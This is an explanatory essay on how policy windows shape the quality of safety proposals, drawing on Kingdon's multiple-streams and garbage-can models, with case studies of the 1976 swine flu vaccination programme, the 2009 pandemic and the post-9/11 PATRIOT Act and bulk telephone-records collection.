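# How sudden demand from policymakers affects the quality of safety proposals

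## What a policy window is and what it rewards

A policy window is a short period in which a government is unusually willing to adopt measures on a problem. Many windows open after a focusing event, a sudden, visible event such as an attack or an outbreak that draws attention to the problem. Officials then want a measure soon, and they choose mostly from proposals that are already available. People who work on safety in fields such as public health, counter-terrorism or artificial intelligence benefit from knowing which kinds of proposal are adopted under those conditions, and whether haste favours ideas that are unproven or oversold.

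In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that experts linked to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. By late March President Gerald Ford had asked Congress for money to vaccinate the whole American population. No pandemic followed, and the government halted the programme in December. Political science has a model for each of two readings of this episode. In the first, health officials promptly used a familiar tool that they were right to have ready. In the second, a frightened government took the only option available, with no time to ask hard questions about it.

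### Kingdon's three streams

The usual starting point is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which tried to explain why the American federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others. Kingdon used documents and some 240 interviews, and concentrated on health and transport (Cairney and Jones, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, 2016). He argued that noticing problems, producing proposals and making political choices are separate activities, which he called streams, and that they can happen in any order (Cairney and Zahariadis, *Multiple streams analysis*, 2016). This was meant to replace the textbook sequence in which officials identify a problem, draw up the options and pick the best one.

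In the problem stream, policymakers face far more troubles than they can attend to. A condition can come to their notice through a worsening indicator, feedback on an existing programme, or a focusing event (Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, *From policy theory to application*). Somebody still has to persuade them that the condition is a problem for government. Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold attention unless it confirmed a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Thomas Birkland similarly found in 1998, as Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, that a focusing event does not automatically open a window. Its effect depends on how much public interest already exists, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

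Proposals develop much more slowly. In a passage reprinted on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon describes a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. He compares this to the primeval soup, in which molecules collide and combine. Most ideas fade. Those that last have usually gone through what he called softening up, which often takes years. Someone floats an idea, others object, the author amends it and floats it again, and specialists gradually get used to it.

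Cairney and Zahariadis list five conditions that an idea must meet to survive. Specialists must find it technically feasible, meaning that they expect it to work if a government carried it out. It must also fit their values. Its likely cost must be tolerable, the public (or the part of it that matters) must be able to accept it, and there must be a reasonable chance that elected politicians will be receptive. Only the first condition concerns whether the measure works, and it rests on specialists' opinions, which may not be based on a trial. An idea can therefore circulate among specialists for ten years and become cheap, familiar and inoffensive without ever being tested.

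The politics stream contains elections, changes of government, the pressure of organised interests and whatever politicians take the national mood to be. A window can open in this stream when power changes hands, or in the problem stream when something goes wrong that policymakers feel they cannot ignore. Herweg and colleagues suggest that policymakers pay most attention to a problem when it threatens their re-election. Their example is Gerhard Schröder's first German government, which had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number and took the matter up only half a year before the next election.

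Someone then has to join the three streams while the window is open. Kingdon calls this person or group a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests effort in getting a particular proposal adopted. Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London who promoted a congestion charge on drivers and tied his own re-election to it, is a clear example. At the federal level, Kingdon saw entrepreneurs as "surfers waiting for the big wave", who can ride the wave but not create it, and most windows close before anyone has used them. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) highlights Kingdon's conclusion that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". On this account, the winning proposal is one that was drafted and circulated before the event that created demand for it.

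### The garbage can

Kingdon built on *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which began from studies of universities and described them as organised anarchies. The members of such an organisation have no consistent goals, do not understand how it gets its results, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice flow through it more or less independently. Each occasion for choice is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to be carrying, and the outcome depends a good deal on what else is in the can.

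In this model, solutions often exist before anyone has a problem for them. Cohen and colleagues call a solution "somebody's product" and give the example of the computer. Somebody already has computers to sell and looks for problems they can solve, rather than waiting for a manager to need help with the payroll. Kingdon adopted this point and added motives for promoting a solution, such as keeping one's job or expanding one's unit. Signé's survey reports a current version from Khanal and colleagues, who argue that large technology companies now work in all of Kingdon's streams because they raise some issues over others, offer their platforms as the remedy, and pay for lobbying and research.

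Cohen and colleagues also simulated the idea on a computer. Each run lasted twenty periods and contained ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems. Each problem attached to a choice raised the energy needed to make that choice. The decision-makers had 66 units of effective energy in total over the run. Solving all twenty problems took 22 units under a light load, 44 under a moderate load and all 66 under a heavy load. In each period, each decision-maker and each problem moved to the open choice closest to completion. Cohen and colleagues ran 324 combinations of load, structure and order of arrival.

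A choice could end by "resolution", when people worked on the attached problems until they had solved them, or by "oversight", when people made it quickly while the problems were attached to other choices. It could also end by "flight", when the problems moved to a more attractive choice, so that the original choice became easy to make but solved none of them. On average the simulated organisations made all but one of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Flight and oversight accounted for 45 per cent of completed choices under the light load, 70 per cent under the moderate load and 64 per cent under the heavy one. In organisations with a hierarchy, important choices that arrived early ended by flight or oversight 86 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for unimportant ones that arrived early.

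Cohen and colleagues' simulation contains no good or bad solutions. It reduces the whole stream of solutions to one coefficient, fixed at 0.6, which sets how much problem-solving each unit of effort produces. The runs therefore show how busy organisations can make many decisions while solving few problems. A government after a shock may seem to fit this description, since it has a heavy load and an important choice to make. But the runs can't show whether the answers people grab in a hurry are worse than the ones they would have found with more time, which is a question for the verbal theory.

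### Two opposed predictions

If Kingdon is right about softening up, policy windows should favour well-prepared ideas. Attention moves on before anyone can finish a new proposal, and the finished ones have already survived years of criticism. A hasty choice would then do limited harm, because other people have already checked the proposals. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem rising and sustained attention only when they know a solution exists. If so, a field with no drafted proposals may never get a window.

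The garbage can model implies the opposite. When people already have solutions they want to promote for their own reasons, and decision-makers are short of time, the solutions that win should be those that are available, simple to explain and confidently promised, since nobody can check the promise before attention moves on. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that policymakers without clear aims sometimes just want to look busy and decisive, and that when a major bill seems likely to pass, all sorts of people hurry to attach their favorite solutions to it. Signé writes that one harm of a badly managed agenda is that windows close before viable solutions have enough evidence. An advocate who fears missing the window has a motive to push a solution without that evidence.

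Later research has found several ways around the softening-up filter, most of which Cairney describes. The usual rules of softening no longer apply in a crisis deep enough to discredit both the old ideas and the people who held them, as Peter Hall found in Britain. Advocates can take a proposal to a more sympathetic institution, or import a policy that another country has already adopted. Policymakers also often choose an idea too vague for anyone to have checked. British policymakers, for example, embraced "prevention", a shift from reactive public services to earlier intervention in people's lives, with little discussion of how to deliver it. According to Signé, Øvald (2024) concludes that getting onto the agenda produces a commitment rather than a finished proposal, and that a different set of actors bargains over it afterwards.

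In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath (2025) objects that assuming a worked-out, viable alternative is already available ignores situations where the facts are highly uncertain. A new virus seems to create such a situation, as does an AI model whose abilities nobody has yet measured.

Both predictions suggest that the measure a government adopts after a shock already existed, at least in outline, before the shock. They differ on whether anyone had tested and criticised the measure, and whether its advocates described it honestly.

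### How far researchers have tested the model

Kingdon's model is widely cited but rarely tested. Michael Jones and colleagues found 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited it and judged that only 311 applied it. Of those 311, 88 per cent were qualitative and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones, who draw on that review, also read 41 studies themselves, mostly from a list that Zahariadis had picked as good illustrations of the approach, and found three that tested hypotheses. Howlett confirmed that in Canada routine windows, such as those that follow elections, are far more common than random ones. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in violence prevention in Texas schools and found that the problem and policy streams were not separate there, because the same people took part in both. The third study tested propositions so broad and so specific to its case that they are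 hard to apply to other cases.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis repeated the count for 2014 to 2022 in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* and found 334 applications among 3,459 articles. They acknowledge the criticism that researchers have defined and measured the key concepts inconsistently, and they describe an international network that now works from shared hypotheses. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg count those hypotheses among the main advances of the past decade in *Alive and Kicking at 40*. Van den Dool and Qiu (2025) reviewed the studies of China in *Policy processes in China* and still call for more analysis of causal relationships.

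The core hypothesis does not cover the quality of proposals. As Herweg and colleagues state it, a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Researchers may count the policy stream as ready once a single alternative passes the survival tests. The outcome being explained is attention to a subject or, in later versions, the adoption of a measure, so confirming the hypothesis would not show whether windows reward bad proposals. Evidence on that has to come from statistical comparisons of hurried and unhurried decisions, and from cases.

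### Premature and oversold

"Bad" is too vague a word for comparing cases because it covers two different faults. A proposal is premature if people urge or adopt it before there is enough evidence, or the technical means, to expect it to work. It is oversold if its advocates claim more for it than the evidence at the time supports.

Adopting a measure prematurely is a different problem from overselling it. Suppose that after a bombing a laboratory offers the government a new explosives scanner. Its engineers tell ministers that the scanner has worked on a bench but has never been used in an airport queue, and the ministers order five hundred anyway. That purchase is premature, even though nobody has oversold the scanner. Now suppose that another firm offers walk-through metal detectors, which years of use have shown to catch guns, and promises that they will end hijacking. The firm has oversold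 a measure that is ready to use. A trial would address the first problem, but the second requires the firm to make more modest claims.

Readiness here means how far people have drafted, tested and criticised a proposal by the time they offer it. A proposal can be further along in one of these respects than in another. For example, an idea can spend ten years in Kingdon's "policy primeval soup" without anyone testing it.

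Four questions, put to every case in the same form, make it possible to compare a vaccination programme with a surveillance law or an AI bill:

1. Did someone write the proposal before the shock or after it?
2. What evidence for it existed then?
3. Did its advocates claim more than that evidence supported?
4. What became of it?

The question about timing only sometimes distinguishes the two models. A proposal written from scratch after the shock and then adopted by a government counts against Kingdon. A proposal written earlier fits both models, so telling them apart depends on the evidence and the claims, and both need sources from the time. Herweg and colleagues advise researchers studying how politicians read the public mood to prefer press interviews given during the policy process, before hindsight could colour them. The same advice applies to what advocates promised. The last question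 is whether the government kept the measure, repealed it, let it lapse or never used it, and whether it worked, where that can be determined.

### What cases cannot show

A list of well-known emergency measures will make policy windows look worse than they are. People write books about hurried programmes that collapsed, but few about hurried regulation that worked. The literature on Kingdon also has a selection problem, since researchers tend to study windows that ended in change. Herweg and colleagues urge them to look also for windows that opened and led to nothing, partly to answer the complaint that the model can explain anything after the event. Failed bills belong in the comparison for the same reason. Shocks are also an unusual kind of window, if Howlett's Canadian finding holds elsewhere.

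A reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Suppose experts put the chance of a deadly epidemic at one in ten, and a vaccination programme costing 1 billion dollars would prevent 50 billion dollars' worth of harm if the epidemic came. The expected benefit is five times the cost, so a sensible government goes ahead, but nine times out of ten the epidemic won't come and the government will look foolish. A reckless measure can also turn out well by luck. The questions about evidence and claims therefore refer to what people knew when they decided, and what later became of the measure cannot change the answers.

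Nobody sees what would have happened without the measure, either. If a country tightens airport screening and has no hijackings for ten years, the screening may have deterred them, or nobody may have been planning any. The swine flu programme is easier to judge than most measures because the pandemic did not come, so the vaccine can have saved hardly anyone from it. There is rarely such clear evidence about a security law passed after an attack or a rule for AI developers.

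## The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

On 12 February 1976 scientists at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus from Fort Dix as swine flu. Four recruits had it, including the one who died, and they had probably caught it from other people rather than from pigs. Hardly anyone under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. For the next four weeks army doctors, state epidemiologists and the World Health Organization searched for further cases. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the official study of the programme, reports that they found thirteen sick men, one of whom had died, and that blood tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, all at Fort Dix. Even there, an ordinary flu strain, A/Victoria, had become dominant.

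CDC's outside advisers on immunisation met on 10 March, when manufacturers had just finished making the influenza vaccine for the following winter. Manufacturers grow the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. David Sencer, then the director of CDC, and Donald Millar, who ran the programme there, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the industry would normally slaughter its roosters at this point and then be unable to resume production for several months.

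The advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible and that, for once, there was time to make vaccine for everybody before it came. One of them, Reuel Stallones, summed up the mood: "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice." Another, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. According to the minutes, the committee agreed that production must proceed and that someone should draw up a plan for giving the vaccine, but not that the vaccine should be given.

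### One deadline for several decisions

Three days later, Sencer finished a memorandum for his superiors that set out four options. The government could do nothing. It could make a "minimum response", in which manufacturers would produce enough vaccine for everyone but the government would buy only part of the supply, for groups such as soldiers and Medicare patients. It could run a purely public programme. Or it could buy vaccine for the whole population and have the states administer it with the help of private doctors. Sencer recommended the last option. He estimated the cost at $134 million and set a goal of vaccinating 213 million people in three months, while admitting that there were "no precedents, nor mechanisms in place".

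Sencer described the choice as "go or no go", with about two weeks to make it. That deadline arguably applied to securing the eggs needed to make the vaccine, but nobody could be vaccinated before the summer. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March, helped the states prepare during the spring, watched the southern hemisphere's flu season and decided in late summer whether to vaccinate anyone or store the doses. Sencer instead combined manufacture, planning and mass vaccination in a single proposal, so the government had to decide on all three by the deadline for the eggs.

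James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked the health department whether the government could order vaccine immediately and decide later how to distribute it. The department cited "jet spread", meaning that air travellers would carry the virus around the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and added that immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination. Cavanaugh did not pursue the idea. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, remembered thinking that the president already had plenty to decide, "so why decide twice?" Officials also worried about how it would look if Ford refused and someone leaked the memorandum, which one of them called "a gun to our head".

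Other governments did less on the same evidence. Britain planned vaccination for high-risk groups and bought a small stockpile, and Canada's health ministry recommended shots for about half the population.

The proposal was only partly developed before the shock. Influenza vaccines had been in use for years, and federal officials had held workshops since 1971 on how to get vaccine to people ahead of a pandemic, which they had failed to do in 1957 and 1968. Influenza vaccination had therefore been through what Kingdon calls "softening up", but the plan to vaccinate everyone within three months had not, since Sencer and one aide wrote it in the three days after the committee met.

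Several of the programme's supporters also hoped it would advance their own causes. Stallones wanted to "strike a blow for epidemiology", which he thought had too little status compared with molecular biology. The assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, had been looking for ways to involve parents and voluntary groups in preventing disease. Jonas Salk, the polio vaccine pioneer, saw a chance to close what he called the "immunity gap". These aims were sincere, but the situation resembles the garbage can model, in which people already have solutions and wait for a suitable problem.

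### How the odds disappeared

Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. The exception was Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent influenza specialist who thought one very likely and had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics arrive every eleven years. One historical review that Neustadt and Fineberg cite found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics. The advisers did not compare their figures at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal hunches, not science.

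Spread and severity were also separate questions. An adviser who gave the virus a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and a 2 per cent chance of being as deadly as the 1918 strain if it did, would put the chance of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500. With 20 per cent for each, the chance would be 1 in 25. Few advisers expected anything so severe, because doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918.

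Sencer wrote in his memorandum that there was "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, after hearing from Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Five days earlier, advisers had considered widespread swine flu less likely than not, and none had predicted that death toll.

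Mathews had asked for the probability, and an official had told him "Unknown". He took that to mean more than zero, and thought no politician could tell voters afterwards that he had done nothing because the risk was only two or five per cent. Cooper would not give Ford a figure either, although he once offered "one to 99".

Ford tried to find out whether the experts disagreed. On 24 March he gathered a group of them in the Cabinet Room and asked for a show of hands. Every hand went up, and nobody spoke when he invited objections. He offered to see doubters alone in the Oval Office, but none came. Many of those present assumed that he had already decided, and one later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. Alexander was not there because nobody had put him on the list. Ford then announced the programme with Salk and Albert Sabin, the other famous developer of a polio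 vaccine, beside him. His wording was more careful than that of Mathews's note. He spoke of "a very real possibility" of an epidemic and said that no one knew how serious the threat was.

The refusal to put a number on the probability of a pandemic mattered again in July. No new outbreak had occurred anywhere for months, and most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. A numerical estimate could have fallen, say from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, which would have given Ford a reason to reconsider.

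### Money, children and insurers

Congress gave Ford the 135 million dollars he asked for, and he signed the appropriation on 15 April. Cooper told the committees that he aimed to reach 95 per cent of Americans, about 200 million people. CDC specialists had never imagined vaccinating more than 150 million.

Trials of the new vaccine began only on 21 April, four weeks after the president had promised it to "every man, woman, and child". By June they had shown that one dose worked well in adults but not in children, because one form of the vaccine gave children too many reactions and the other failed to protect them. Two doses might work, but the manufacturers had planned for one dose per person. The planners of the trials had also ignored outside scientists who urged them in March to test two doses. By November, when a second set of trials had settled the dosage, there was enough suitable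 vaccine for about one child in twelve.

Insurance caused the longest delay. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the manufacturer Wyeth to a child who caught polio after receiving its vaccine, because the company had not given an adequate warning. CDC staff saw the danger to future programmes, and in January 1976, before the Fort Dix outbreak, they proposed that the federal government take over such liability. Sencer and Millar recall that the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note that read "This is not a problem."

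On 25 June the casualty insurers' representative in Washington told health officials that no company would insure the makers of swine flu vaccine. The insurers feared the cost of defending huge numbers of claims, including baseless ones, more than the vaccine itself. The manufacturers went on producing vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it. Congress was unsympathetic, and a bill to protect the manufacturers stalled.

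At the start of August, an unrelated outbreak rescued the programme. The press began to report deaths from an unknown respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Congressional staff and health department lawyers drafted a new bill over a weekend, under which people injured by the vaccine would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The bill slowed after CDC announced on 5 August that the disease, soon known as Legionnaires' disease, was not swine flu. Both chambers still passed it on 10 August, the House before its members had copies, and Ford signed it two days later.

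### Forty million vaccinations

Vaccination started on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found nothing wrong with the vaccine. CDC had expected some coincidental deaths among so many old people but had not warned the public or prepared the states.

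By mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Sencer and Millar give a figure of 45 million. Coverage ranged from about 80 per cent of adults in the best-performing small states to 10 per cent or less elsewhere. No pandemic appeared. The few new human cases included a man in Missouri, whose infection doctors could not trace directly to pigs, and several people in Wisconsin who had been around sick pigs.

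In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's surveillance of side effects, had expected some neurological complications, and this syndrome was among the likely ones, but his superiors had no plan for what to do if it appeared. They could not describe the risk on a consent form until they had measured it. Because there was no swine flu to justify even a small risk, Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December.

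In January 1977 CDC's advisers estimated that vaccination caused one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 people, and Neustadt and Fineberg give the risk of death as 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to 200 to 400 additional cases and about 20 deaths. The government never resumed mass vaccination. It later released vaccine containing the swine strain, but only in a combined form for people at high risk from A/Victoria.

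### Who was at fault

Joseph Califano, who succeeded Mathews, commissioned Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had happened. They rejected the popular suspicion that Ford had acted for electoral reasons; his aides had warned him that he could not win politically whatever he did. Neustadt and Fineberg listed seven failings, for which the advisers and the politicians were not equally responsible.

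The specialists were overconfident in theories built on very little evidence, such as Kilbourne's eleven-year cycle. Personal agendas that happened to coincide also strengthened their conviction, though Mathews too came to office with a strong belief in preventive medicine. Third, health professionals were too eager to make their lay superiors do the right thing. Neustadt and Fineberg direct this criticism mainly at Sencer, who in their view acted as a salesman when he should have laid out the evidence and let elected officials judge it.

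Advisers and politicians shared the blame for deciding more than they had to in March, since Sencer combined the decisions and the White House chose not to separate them. Both groups also failed to set out the uncertainties in a way that would let them reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg thought they should have answered a fuller version of Alexander's question by saying what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead.

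Sencer's superiors were chiefly at fault for not questioning the scientific reasoning and the practical arrangements. Cooper was in the best position to probe the plan, but as a doctor he shared its premise, and Mathews and Ford's staff had little time and even less expertise. Health officials were mostly to blame for the carelessness about the press and the long-term reputation of public institutions, and Ford made it worse by announcing the programme himself in the middle of a primary campaign.

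By the definitions used here, committing the country to vaccination was premature, because there was no evidence of spread beyond one camp and the dose had not been trialled. Ordering the vaccine was not premature, since manufacturers knew how to make it and faced a real deadline for obtaining eggs. Sencer and Cooper also oversold the programme, Sencer with the phrase "strong possibility" and Cooper with a target that CDC's own staff thought unreachable.

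### Sencer and Millar's defence

Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Almost thirty years later, he and Millar argued that health officials facing a possibly deadly threat should do too much rather than too little. They compared the programme's direct cost of 137 million dollars with the "inestimable but astronomical" cost of a pandemic. They accepted that the president's prominent role was a mistake, and even that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence of the Fort Dix outbreak deserved "serious question and debate".

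The comparison of costs is a good argument for making the vaccine, but it does not settle whether to inject it, because officials could have kept the doses ready and waited for a second outbreak. The harm also went beyond the expense and the cases of paralysis. A CDC official blamed the programme for a rise in measles, saying it had drawn resources away from other work, and CDC lost much of its unusually good reputation with reporters.

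Their better argument is that waiting might have been fatal. Sencer's staff calculated in the spring that most vaccination programmes would need two to three months, while a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two. The programme's record partly supports this. In its best week it reached 6.4 million people, and at that rate 200 million would have taken 31 weeks. Several state officials who doubted the threat told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people much faster in a real emergency, which is plausible but untested. But the same arithmetic also counts against Sencer's original plan, which called for 213 million vaccinations in three months. And because nobody could be vaccinated before October, waiting until September to decide would have delayed vaccinations very little. Alexander had urged Sencer in April to hold off if there was no further evidence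 of significant outbreaks by then.

Sencer and Millar seem to misremember, in their own favour, how CDC treated the 1918 pandemic. They say that CDC deliberately played it down and that a member of the health secretary's staff raised it with the White House. Mathews's note certainly exaggerated the danger. But the second item under "Facts" in Sencer's own memorandum linked the new virus to the 1918 pandemic and gave the number of Americans that pandemic had killed.

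### The 2009 pandemic

Fineberg dedicated an electronic edition of the study to Neustadt's memory in April 2009, as another swine-origin influenza virus was spreading through Mexico and the United States. In June, the Government Executive column *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared the government's position with Ford's, in that it risked either neglecting its duty to protect the public or giving people an unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment.

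This time the American government committed to producing a vaccine before deciding whether to run a vaccination campaign. In May the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, committed about a billion dollars to clinical trials and bulk production. CDC's advisers recommended at the end of July which groups should be vaccinated first, and vaccination began in October. A 2005 law already allowed the government to shield manufacturers from most lawsuits, so the insurance crisis did not recur.

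Separating the decision to produce a vaccine from the decision to use it was easier in 2009 than it would have been in 1976, because the virus kept spreading. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June, and by the time officials had to decide about vaccination, they had far more evidence than an outbreak in one army camp. Slow production, rather than the extra decision, meant that most of the vaccine still arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

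The 2009 pandemic turned out to be fairly mild. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* gives a CDC estimate of 8,870 to 18,300 American deaths, compared with 34,000 in the pandemic of 1968–69. Communication remained a weakness. In *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, Gerwin (2012) found that press coverage, official messages and public beliefs about the vaccine diverged, even though officials had paid close attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons.

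Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, criticised the 2009 international response for a different reason. In an article quoted by the magazine Inside Story, they blamed the alarm on the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans" and said the organization had dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. If they were right, officials erred by being reluctant to depart from a plan prepared years earlier, rather than by writing one too hastily.

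## United States security policy after 11 September 2001

Nearly 3,000 people died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and letters containing anthrax spores killed five more that autumn. The federal government responded with new powers, agencies and a great deal of equipment. Some of these measures were much more developed than others when the government adopted them. The USA PATRIOT Act, the main surveillance law, drew on ideas that officials had promoted for years. The government also paid for machines to detect explosives on airline passengers, a method of spotting terrorists by their behaviour, and a new anthrax vaccine. It committed to all three before anyone had shown that they worked.

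### Old requests in a new bill

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. According to *Patriot Act turns 25* (King, 2026), the act's main effects were to give terrorism investigators wider access to phone and electronic communications and to business and financial records, and to let intelligence and law enforcement agencies share more information.

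Much of the USA PATRIOT Act was older than the attacks. One disputed part concerned national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without going to a court. Criminal Legal News notes that statutes of 1978 and 1986 had already authorised such letters, and Michael Woods, a former FBI agent, counted five separate powers to demand such records that existed before the Act.

Congress had also turned down some of the ideas before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader authority to use roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to the next. Congress left this out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law, then granted a version for criminal cases in 1998. The PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations. It also applied the rules for logging dialled telephone numbers to internet traffic, which the Justice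 Department had proposed in 2000. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, still defends the Act. He told King that it largely extended "common-sense authorities" to national security cases, and that criminal investigators had used some of them for years.

Kingdon's model fits this episode well. Officials had drafted the measures, specialists had grown used to them, and the attacks created the demand. Objections had held some of the measures back, and the attacks did not resolve those objections, but legislators had become less willing to raise them.

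Congress examined the text very little. On 12 October, as the House of Representatives took up the bill, Peter DeFazio, a Democrat from Oregon, complained, "This is still warm. It just came off the Xerox machine." Molloy (2026), in *The Patriot Act Turns 25*, recounts from the Congressional Record that DeFazio asked the leadership for a weekend to read it. The House passed the bill that day. After a further rewrite, the Senate approved it by 98 votes to 1.

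On the day of the signing, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that Congress had acted "with only one public hearing and little debate". Bush called the Act "carefully drafted and considered". That was true of some provisions, but not of the bill as a whole, which members had voted on before they could read it. He also called the Act essential to preventing more atrocities, but nobody had tested that claim for most of its provisions.

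As a safeguard, Congress set sixteen of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. They included roving wiretaps, several provisions on sharing intelligence, and section 215, which dealt with business records. Other provisions were permanent from the start, such as section 213, which allows agents to search a property and tell the owner only afterwards. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent and set new expiry dates for roving wiretaps and section 215.

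### Section 215 and the telephone records

Before 2001, the FBI could ask a special court that meets in secret to order the release of business records in an intelligence case, but only from a few kinds of company, such as hotels, storage firms and vehicle-rental agencies. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed that limit, extended the power to "any tangible things" and lowered the standard the FBI had to meet.

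Soon after the attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting Americans' telephone records on the president's authority alone. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the digital-rights lawyer Cindy Cohn write in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) that in 2006 the government secretly adopted a novel interpretation of section 215 as the programme's legal basis. Until then it had used the section only for more targeted requests.

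Telephone companies now had to hand over records of domestic calls in bulk, including those of people who weren't suspected of anything. The records gave the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years. The NSA wanted to find unknown members of terrorist networks by tracing who had called whom. Analysts can do that for past calls only if somebody has kept everyone's records.

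In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked classified documents that revealed the programme to the public. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, published a review concluding that section 215 did not give the programme an adequate legal basis, and that the programme had shown "minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". Even after classified briefings, the Board could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme also had not directly contributed to the discovery of a previously unknown plot, according to a passage reproduced by Free Government Information, a site run by librarians.

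Ten of the Board's twelve recommendations were unanimous, but the recommendation to end the programme was not. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook each wrote a dissent. Brand argued for judging a preventive programme over a longer period, and not only by whether it had already exposed a plot. That is a reasonable principle, but by then the programme had run under section 215 for more than seven years, and officials who badly wanted a success to cite had not found one that persuaded the majority. Schneier and Cohn write that the NSA's examples regularly fail to withstand scrutiny.

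A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The section's latest expiry date fell at the beginning of June, and on 2 June President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215. The telephone companies now kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a specific identifier, such as a number associated with international terrorism. The law also created a panel of outside experts to assist the secret court.

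Congress let the expanded power lapse in March 2020, although the government can still use it in investigations that began earlier. A second power, which let investigators target a foreigner suspected of terrorism without showing a link to a foreign group or government, lapsed at the same time. The government had never used this second power as of November 2019, according to the *Factsheet* from Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative.

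Haste explains only part of this history. A few more weeks of debate in 2001 might have produced narrower wording than "any tangible things", but the government adopted its interpretation of that phrase almost five years later, in secret. Congress then renewed the section more than once without the open debate that might have exposed the problem. The expiry dates led to reform only after Snowden's leak, when members of Congress and their voters knew what the section permitted in practice.

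### The case for sharing intelligence

Of the Patriot Act's provisions, those on sharing information most plausibly fixed a problem that contributed to the attacks. Rules and habits that officials called "the wall" kept intelligence from criminal investigators. In August 2001 an FBI criminal investigator wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, but colleagues told him that the wall forbade it. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that these colleagues had misunderstood the rules. It still judged in 2004 that the information-sharing provisions were beneficial on balance. The evidence for them was therefore much better than for collecting telephone records in bulk, although clearer instructions might have achieved some of the same benefit without a new law.

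Events since then are consistent with that judgement but cannot confirm it. *Misunderstanding 9/11* (Byman, 2026) calls the country's record impressive because it has prevented another mass-casualty jihadist attack at home, and al-Qaeda's core organisation has not struck in the United States or Europe for over a decade. *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former intelligence officials think the country is better equipped to disrupt plots but still struggles with the costs. Nobody can separate the effect of shared intelligence from those of military action abroad, reinforced cockpit doors and al-Qaeda's own decline.

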